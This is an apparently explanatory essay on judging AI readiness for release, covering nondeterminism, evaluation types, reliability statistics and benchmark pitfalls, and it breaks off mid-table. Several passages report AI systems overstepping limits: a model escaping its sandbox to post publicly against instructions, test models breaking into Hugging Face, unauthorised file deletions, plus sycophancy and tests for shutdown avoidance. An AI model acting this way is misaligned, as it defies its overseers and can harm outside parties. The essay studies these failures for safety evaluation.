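# When is an AI system ready for public release? Benchmarks, capability evaluations and safety tests as separate criteria

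## What has to be settled before an AI system is released

Releasing an AI system means giving people access to it through a product such as a chatbot or coding tool, or through a programming interface (API) that other firms use to build their own products. Before release, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has to judge whether the system does its job, what harm its abilities could enable, and how it will behave when large numbers of people use it. Each judgment needs its own kind of evidence. A model that does very well on a programming exam can still delete the wrong files, and greater programming skill may also make it more useful to someone who wants to break into computer networks.

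Developers of ordinary software write down what the program should do and then check that it does. This method works only partly for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, because they can give different answers to the same question.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and scores every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of one. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 draws.

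*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes each draw as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. If token *i* has the score *y*ᵢ, there are *N* tokens to choose from and the temperature is *T*, then the probability of token *i*, in the form that *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives, is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

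If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being chosen at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's chance rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and drops to 51% at a temperature of 2. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single different draw can change the whole answer. For example, a reply about a refund that opens with "Yes" will probably end differently from one that opens with "Unfortunately".

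Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same request sometimes produces different text. This happens because chips round the numbers they add up, and the order of the additions, which affects the rounding, can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the chip is handling at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several processors, batch sizes and models. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed from run to run, but those between 0.2 and 0.8, where more than one continuation is plausible, varied significantly. At temperatures above zero, this variation could change the text noticeably. Longer answers were more exposed because they contain more tokens.

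An AI system can give two people different answers to the same question even when it is working properly, so a tester who sees one good answer has seen only one sample of the answers it could give.

### The model and the system around it

People almost always use an AI model as part of a system that also includes standing instructions, tools, filters and an interface. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), likens the model to an engine and the system to the complete product built around it.

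The same weakness has different effects in different products. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may make up a refund policy. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, it may issue the wrong one or report a payment it never made. This is why Singapore AISI warns that a high rank on a public leaderboard does not guarantee that a model is fit for deployment. The model may still fail when it is connected to a company's own data or to filters, or when its task runs over many turns. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car, which is not safe just because its model recognises objects well while parking. The car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

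A developer can make an AI system safer without changing the model inside it, for example by adding a filter, rewording an instruction or removing a tool. The test results then apply to that particular combination of model, filters, instructions and tools, so some may no longer hold if the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter.

### Forms of release, and what the developer can undo

"Release" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in how many people they reach and in how easily the developer can back out.

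The most restricted form of deployment is internal use, where a company's own employees work with the model. The company can end this whenever it likes, though it can't always undo what the model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tried an unreleased model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the internal messaging tool, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to keep it from outside systems) and then posted. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but the method stayed public because other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it. After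 incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored it in limited form with new safeguards.

That leak did little damage, but in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, compared such cases to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. The comparison is fair, so even internal use requires some of the evidence one would want before a release.

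In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outside users, on conditions it can change or end. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026 at the request of the US government, which was to approve each customer's access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* reports that general release followed in July, after further testing by a unit of the US Commerce Department.

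General release opens a system to the public through a product or an API. The model still runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can replace or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with US export restrictions and restored it when the government lifted them, Hindustan Times reports. Withdrawal stops new harm from the model, but it doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed or remove code they have already installed.

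A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, cannot recall the copies people download. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is free to download, and companies can retrain it for their own purposes and run it on their own machines. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, described how it had dealt with this problem. In 2019 it released the GPT-2 models one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out, and it published the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse. For GPT-3, in 2020, it chose an API instead, partly because with an open release "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses turn up. OpenAI also wanted the revenue, as it said at the time, and it acknowledged that open weights help outside researchers and people who want to run a model locally. Even so, a developer that cannot switch a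 model off after release has to find out some things beforehand that it could otherwise learn by watching people use it.

### Performance, capability and safety

The evidence for a release bears on separate criteria, which are easiest to distinguish by the question each is used to answer.

Performance is how well the system does the work people will actually bring to it, including how often it fails.

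Capability here means what the model could enable, at its best, in fields where great ability could cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers look for the most the model can do because an attacker would too, so a high score is a reason for caution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level the company calls Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, this result was a reason for stronger safeguards.

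The safety question is how the system behaves and whether its safeguards hold. A safeguard is anything that limits harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or monitoring it. Measuring ability doesn't answer this question, because a model can behave well or badly whether it is weak or strong.

The three criteria can give different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has a coding agent, a system that reads a program, edits its files and runs commands. The current version solves 60 out of 100 programming tasks and the new one solves 75. Testers then have both versions attack a practice server with ten planted security flaws. The current version finds two flaws and the new one finds six. The testers also review 1,000 ordinary work sessions for each version and count the actions that nobody had authorised, such as deleting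 a folder or uploading code to a public page. They find 3 for the current version and 12 for the new one.

The first result favours release, and the other two count against it. All three measurements are correct, and testing on more programming tasks wouldn't reconcile them, because the results may well have common causes. Skill at reading code helps an agent both repair programs and attack them. Persistence gets it past a failing test and can also get it past a deliberate barrier.

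Averaging the results into one readiness score would not help either, because customers get the 15 extra solved tasks, while the attacks may harm strangers whose servers have the flaws. The remedies also differ. The company could filter out requests to attack servers, which would make the model harder to misuse without changing its ability. It could train the agent to ask before it deletes anything, although this would interrupt users more often. Or it could offer the new version only to customers it has vetted.

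The contest described above is a real case of much the same thing. The model that got out of its sandbox had also found a significantly better way to train the small network. Earlier models were less persistent, failed to find a hole, and gave up on the posting. OpenAI attributes both the model's usefulness and its additional opportunities for unwanted action to its persistence.

Writers use the basic terms differently, which causes avoidable confusion. In machine learning, "testing" a model often means trying it on data held back from training. Software engineers mean running a program to see whether it behaves as expected, and people in governance are often thinking of risks to society. Xia and colleagues propose "evaluation" as the umbrella term for all assessment, including assessment that doesn't involve running the system. They keep "testing" for running the system against chosen cases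 and "benchmarking" for comparison on reference tasks. Their "capability evaluation" covers every ability of a general model, dangerous or not.

From here on, "evaluation" keeps that broad sense. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare performance. A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do in a field where ability could cause serious harm. Xia and colleagues use the term more broadly. A safety test examines a model's behaviour and safeguards, regardless of how capable the model is. Red teaming is a method in which people or programs deliberately look for failures, and it can be used in either capability evaluations or safety tests.

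### The checks OpenAI described in May 2025

Developers rarely describe their whole pre-release process in one place. OpenAI came close in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its explanation of the GPT-4o rollback.

| Check | What OpenAI did | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Evidence to weigh |
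| Expert spot checks | Had experienced staff spend time with the model and judge how it felt to use | Evidence to weigh |
| Safety evaluations | Looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users; also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Frontier-risk tests | Checked the most advanced models for the ability to cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or bioweapons | Could block a launch |
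| Red teaming | Had insiders and outsiders attack advanced models and risky new features | Part of the safety review |
| Small A/B tests | Gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at ratings, preferences and usage | Evidence to weigh |

OpenAI used the word "blocking" only for its safety evaluations, and even among these, the tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception served more to track progress than to stop a launch. The frontier-risk tests could stop a launch because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 ruled out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. What counted as sufficient was a matter of judgement, on which an internal advisory group made recommendations. The company's leadership could approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions.

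The list has an obvious gap when compared with the three criteria. Its rules could block a launch over misuse or dangerous abilities, but whether to block one over poor behaviour towards ordinary, well-meaning users was mostly left to someone's judgment at the time.

The list has mainly grown since then. In the same post, OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was rough measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned, in some cases, an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before launch. The promise about behaviour seems to have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model failed to stay within its authorised scope.

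OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check that estimates how a candidate model is likely to behave in ordinary use, rather than what it can do under pressure. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the candidate write a new one, and counts the bad replies. The check can't detect behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, so OpenAI uses it to supplement red teaming and targeted evaluations.

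The larger changes came after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, so checks now begin well before public release. The post's list of new processes also includes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Only seven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described them as an aspiration, so the current ones may not be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

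Outside assessors are also taking a larger part. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would place assessors inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards for such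 assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

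## Why one acceptance test cannot settle readiness for a system that varies

OpenAI's launch process has no single test that settles whether a model is ready. In many industries, the buyer of a machine does have such a test, called an acceptance test. The buyer and supplier agree on what the machine must do and the conditions for testing it, then sign off if it passes. For example, a railway's contract for a train door controller might require the doors to close within three seconds at any temperature from −20 to 40 °C, and to reopen if they meet an obstacle. An engineer can test those cases in a climate chamber and reasonably expect the controller to behave the same way next month.

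This works because the requirements are in writing, so everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. The engineer also knows the conditions the doors will meet, gets repeatable results, and can be sure the controller in the chamber is the one that will go into the train.

A general-purpose AI system breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. The classical definition of reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can yet apply this definition directly to AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or issuing refunds.

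One difficulty is defining failure. In one paper's example, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the right person, so no harm follows, but an impostor who guessed a reference could have used the same shortcut. Whether the first call was a success depends on a rule that somebody has to write down beforehand. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the usual engineering advice to make the claim explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. An airline can do this for a booking agent, but nobody can write down every requirement for a chatbot that people consult about contracts, homework and chest pain.

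The inputs are just as open-ended. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that even ordinary software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment by testing it in another. Some users of an AI system are also hostile and reword a forbidden request until one version works, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to their chances of success.

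Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. A developer that updates its model every few weeks seldom has that time.

Random failures are easier to handle than design mistakes, and engineers routinely certify parts that fail at random. They run many bearings until they wear out, measure how long they last, and fit a spare where one failure would be dangerous. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and its failures look random only because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. A spare copy of the program has the same faults. Even versions written by separate teams tend to fail together,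 according to Littlewood and Strigini, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, running a language model three times and taking the majority answer removes occasional slips but keeps the mistakes the model makes every time.

### Readiness levels

For technology still in development, engineers often use a scale instead of a pass mark. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. Level 3 requires a proof of concept, and level 6 requires a prototype that works in an environment like the real one. A technology reaches level 9 when it has flown successfully on a mission. The scale stops people from treating a good laboratory result as proof that a technology will work in space.

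Lavin and Renard (2020), in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, adapted the idea to machine learning, where they thought developers typically rushed the work. A fuller version by Lavin and others, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), adds a level 0 for research that may not have data yet. To leave level 0, a team has to state its principles, hypotheses and research plan, and say how ready its data are. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), which compares several such scales, notes that a research lead, such as a PhD supervisor, also reviews the mathematics.

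The machine-learning version lets a project move back to earlier levels, which suits the technology because problems found late often begin in earlier stages. If a hospital's trial shows that a model misreads scans from a new machine, the team has to go back to its data, because more testing of the finished product won't help much.

A readiness level describes a technology in a particular use. A model that has drafted emails for years may be at level 9 for that task and level 4 for prescribing drugs, so a general-purpose model has no single level. A level also doesn't show how often a system fails. Researchers are still trying to make such scales easier to apply. *RAIL* (2026), for example, presents an automatic classifier of AI readiness.

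### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Rounding makes answers vary even at temperature zero, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also do many more additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks.

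The order of additions changes mainly because a server processes requests in batches whose size varies with demand, so a person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that the order changes because a chip's many processing units finish their work in an unpredictable order. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's reasoning that when a model computes its next token, there is usually no step where the result depends on which unit finishes first.

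Engineers can prevent this by rewriting the calculations so that their order stays the same whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs before such a change and all outputs matching after it, with about 34% overhead.

If a language model always gave the same answer to the same input, testers could reproduce a failure and check whether a fix had worked. The model would still be less predictable than a door controller, because a customer who writes "end my plan" might consistently get a different response from one who writes "cancel my subscription". If the model had the refund policy wrong, it would also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asked in the same words.

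### How one average hides two different systems

Suppose an agent attempts each task in a test once and solves 90% of them. Very different kinds of behaviour could produce this result, and repeating each task would distinguish between them.

There are two common ways to score repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Rabanser and colleagues trace the second to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers. If there are *T* tasks, and each independent attempt at task *t* succeeds with probability *p*ₜ, then

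$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of solving each task, while agent B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the other 10%.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. If eight customers ask for the same refund, agent A has a 57% chance of getting at least one of them wrong, while agent B will handle all eight the same way.

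Rabanser and colleagues consider the second kind far more manageable, and for unattended work they are right, because the company can find the tasks agent B cannot do and send them to a person. Agent A has an advantage when answers are easy to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can rerun it until the tests pass, and will nearly always get a working program. Rerunning agent B on the tasks it cannot do would waste money. The figure to use depends on whether the user gets several tries or must accept the first result.

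### What repeated runs of real agents show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a general-assistance benchmark that involves web browsing and handling files. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

To measure whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently, they take the share of runs in which it solved a task, subtract the share in which it failed, and square the difference. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. Over many runs, agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure has to be used alongside accuracy.

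This is one of twelve metrics, which the researchers group under four headings.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Success varied between runs for all models; agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of each task, simulated tool faults, changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats; many still stumbled over rewordings |
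| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates in newer models; on GAIA, it became no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy had risen substantially. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more in which one it uses.

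The finding comes from only two benchmarks, each run with a single harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools). The τ-bench part is small because an earlier check found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so some of these models' variation came from ordinary random sampling. Stronger models have come out since. Even so, the low consistency across all 15 models is good evidence that greater accuracy hasn't made models consistent.

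A model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, so one objection is that inconsistency will disappear as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep giving them harder ones. Their reply seems right to me, though reliability on any fixed set of easy tasks may well stop being a problem.

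How consistent a product needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. A programmer who reads each suggestion before using it can tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but a company that lets the agent issue refunds unattended probably can't.

The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Five runs per task are enough to reveal an agent whose results often vary, but they will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

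### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a tester runs a system *n* times and sees no failures. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

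$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes *n* test runs without a failure, the "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such runs, the bound is 0.1%. If people then have 10 million conversations with the system, the test can't rule out 10,000 failures, though there may be none.

A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 3,000, or nearly 16,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Strictly speaking, fixing the fault creates a new system and the count starts again, although a developer will naturally want to count the other 2,999 runs as clean.

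The rule also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and the tester notices every failure. Running 100 prompts 30 times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 100 situations. If the automatic judge misses half the bad answers, the bound on the true failure rate doubles.

### The limits of testing for rare failures

The same arithmetic had already made the safety of self-driving cars hard to test. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about Kalra and Paddock's work, reports that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. A hundred cars driving day and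 night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. RAND, the research organisation behind the report, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, the rule of three requires only about 4 million miles without a reported injury. For some claims, though, Kalra and Paddock calculate that hundreds of billions of miles are needed.

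Aircraft have stricter requirements still. The best-known one allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average.

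They also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug they found, and predict its eventual reliability from the rate of improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take around 340,000 years.

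Littlewood and Strigini explain why the improvement slows down. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and removing each of them helps less. In their data from a command-and-control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as testing continued, an improvement of less than four times for nearly twelve times as much testing. They also derive a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no other knowledge of the system. If the system has run for time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it will survive a further time *t* is

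$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, then, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is only 50%.

AI developers can accumulate test experience faster than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for software in general. The weak points are then the realism of the simulation and the reliability of the judge that decides whether an answer is correct. The judge's reliability matters particularly for language models, because developers often use another language model as the judge. A developer can learn little about one-in-a-million failures from a hundred million test conversations if the judge makes a mistake once in a thousand.

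### Aviation's reply

Airliners fly with software that nobody has tested for a million years, so the aviation industry certifies how the software is made as well as testing the result. According to the standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, methods for estimating the probability of software errors don't give trustworthy enough results. The standard therefore sets no numerical target for such errors and instead gives guidelines on good practice and documentation.

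Littlewood and Strigini argued that the industry demanded a very low failure rate, could not prove that it had achieved one, and so accepted a different and insufficient kind of evidence. A development method's good record isn't sufficient evidence either. If a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next system will fall short.

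Defenders of the standard replied that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, regulators are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini answered in 2011 that choosing between development methods still means judging which of them makes accidents less likely, and that the industry had collected surprisingly little evidence on this. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a position in between. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that when they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

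The same disagreement exists over cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. The car's developers have taken many precautions before it reaches the road, so test miles add to confidence they already have. This criticism is fair, but it means the earlier evidence has to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand, and who therefore has to believe the claim more or less from the start.

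Aviation's approach transfers to AI only in part. An engineer can trace a line of flight software to a requirement, but the numbers in a trained network don't correspond to requirements in this way. AI developers also change their methods too often to build a long record with any of them. Safety cases can combine test results with evidence about how a developer works, but they can't make up for the lack of a track record.

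A more promising option is to avoid needing such high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needs separate protection against the remaining risk. A company could treat a customer-service agent similarly, using an ordinary program to refuse any refund above £100 whatever the agent decides. The company would then have to worry less about how often the agent is wrong.

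### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. With a language model, a tester can also estimate how close a harmless answer came to being harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, uses these estimates to forecast failures that haven't yet appeared.

They begin with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a refusal 99 times and dangerous instructions the hundredth time has an elicitation probability of about 1%. They estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

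They then look at the riskiest queries. The more queries people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues find that this growth tends to follow a regular curve. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of *n* queries, their method amounts to assuming that, for large *n*,

$$-\log p(n) = c\,n^{-\beta}$$

They estimate the constants *c* and *β* from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The exponent has halved from 6 to 3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. A test with 1,000 queries would probably have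 shown no failures.

Small risks also add up. If people send 10,000 queries and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, it was that close in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they would lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems.

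They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and looked for any that would make the model choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were again fairly accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may act differently when it has real tools.

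A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and because each curve is based on only ten queries, an unusual sample can skew the forecast. The largest extrapolation the researchers checked was a thousandfold, while popular services handle billions of queries a day. They expect the method to work at that scale, but considered it too expensive to generate the millions to billions of queries needed to check.

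The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same mix as those in the test. A developer can approximate this by sampling past conversations, as long as people keep using the system in the same way. But new abilities attract new uses, and an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal will send queries outside the old mix. Testers have to search for the failures such an attacker could find.

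## What benchmark scores show and leave out

Most AI launches come with a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark's tasks are fixed, so it is poorly suited to finding rare failures or imitating hostile users. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, write that benchmarks have given researchers shared goals. They also point out that companies now use the scores to decide on releases and to advertise them, and that purchasing guidelines and policy debates rely on the scores too, although a fixed test is weak evidence of how a product performs in real use.

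### How a score is produced

For about eighteen months, companies routinely published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tasks, which come from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets a report of a bug that programmers have already fixed, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that fixes the bug.

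A program then grades the change with two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other checks that the rest of the software still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so a repair that passes 19 of 20 tests gets no credit. The benchmark score is the share of tasks solved.

Besides the tasks, that percentage depends on the number of attempts, the grader and the harness, which determines which tools the model has and how much it can remember. Other benchmarks may use an answer key, a person or another language model as the grader.

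Small errors in how a benchmark is set up or graded can change scores substantially. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) ran seven freely downloadable models on four well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version they had prepared, the correct answer to all 500 questions was option A, so a program that always answered A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, it would have scored 23.8%. They also found that some of one model's apparent mathematics failures were answers in a format the grading program couldn't process. Changing the instructions, for example by asking the models to reason before answering, changed the models' ranking.

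### What a score is good for

Benchmarks work best when a developer changes only the system being tested. Suppose a company runs the same tasks with the same harness after each change to its chatbot. If an update meant to make the chatbot friendlier cuts its arithmetic score from 92% to 81%, the company will know the same day, and its engineers can read the questions that went from right to wrong. Users might take weeks to report the problem, and their complaints would be harder to trace to the update.

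A low benchmark score can also be enough to rule a system out. A coding agent that fixes 15% of ordinary bugs isn't ready to work unattended, and the company doesn't need a user study to know that. It should still read some of the failures before deciding, because the grader or the test harness may have caused the low score. A high score isn't enough to show that a system is ready, for reasons discussed below.

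### Putting an error bar on a score

Chance alone can produce a small lead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that it might have contained. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

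$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose the old version of a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and the new version answers 410. Their scores are 80% and 82%, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points. Squaring these errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference. The new version leads by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to +6.9.

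This calculation wastes information, because both versions answered the same questions. Suppose their results overlap like this:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong |
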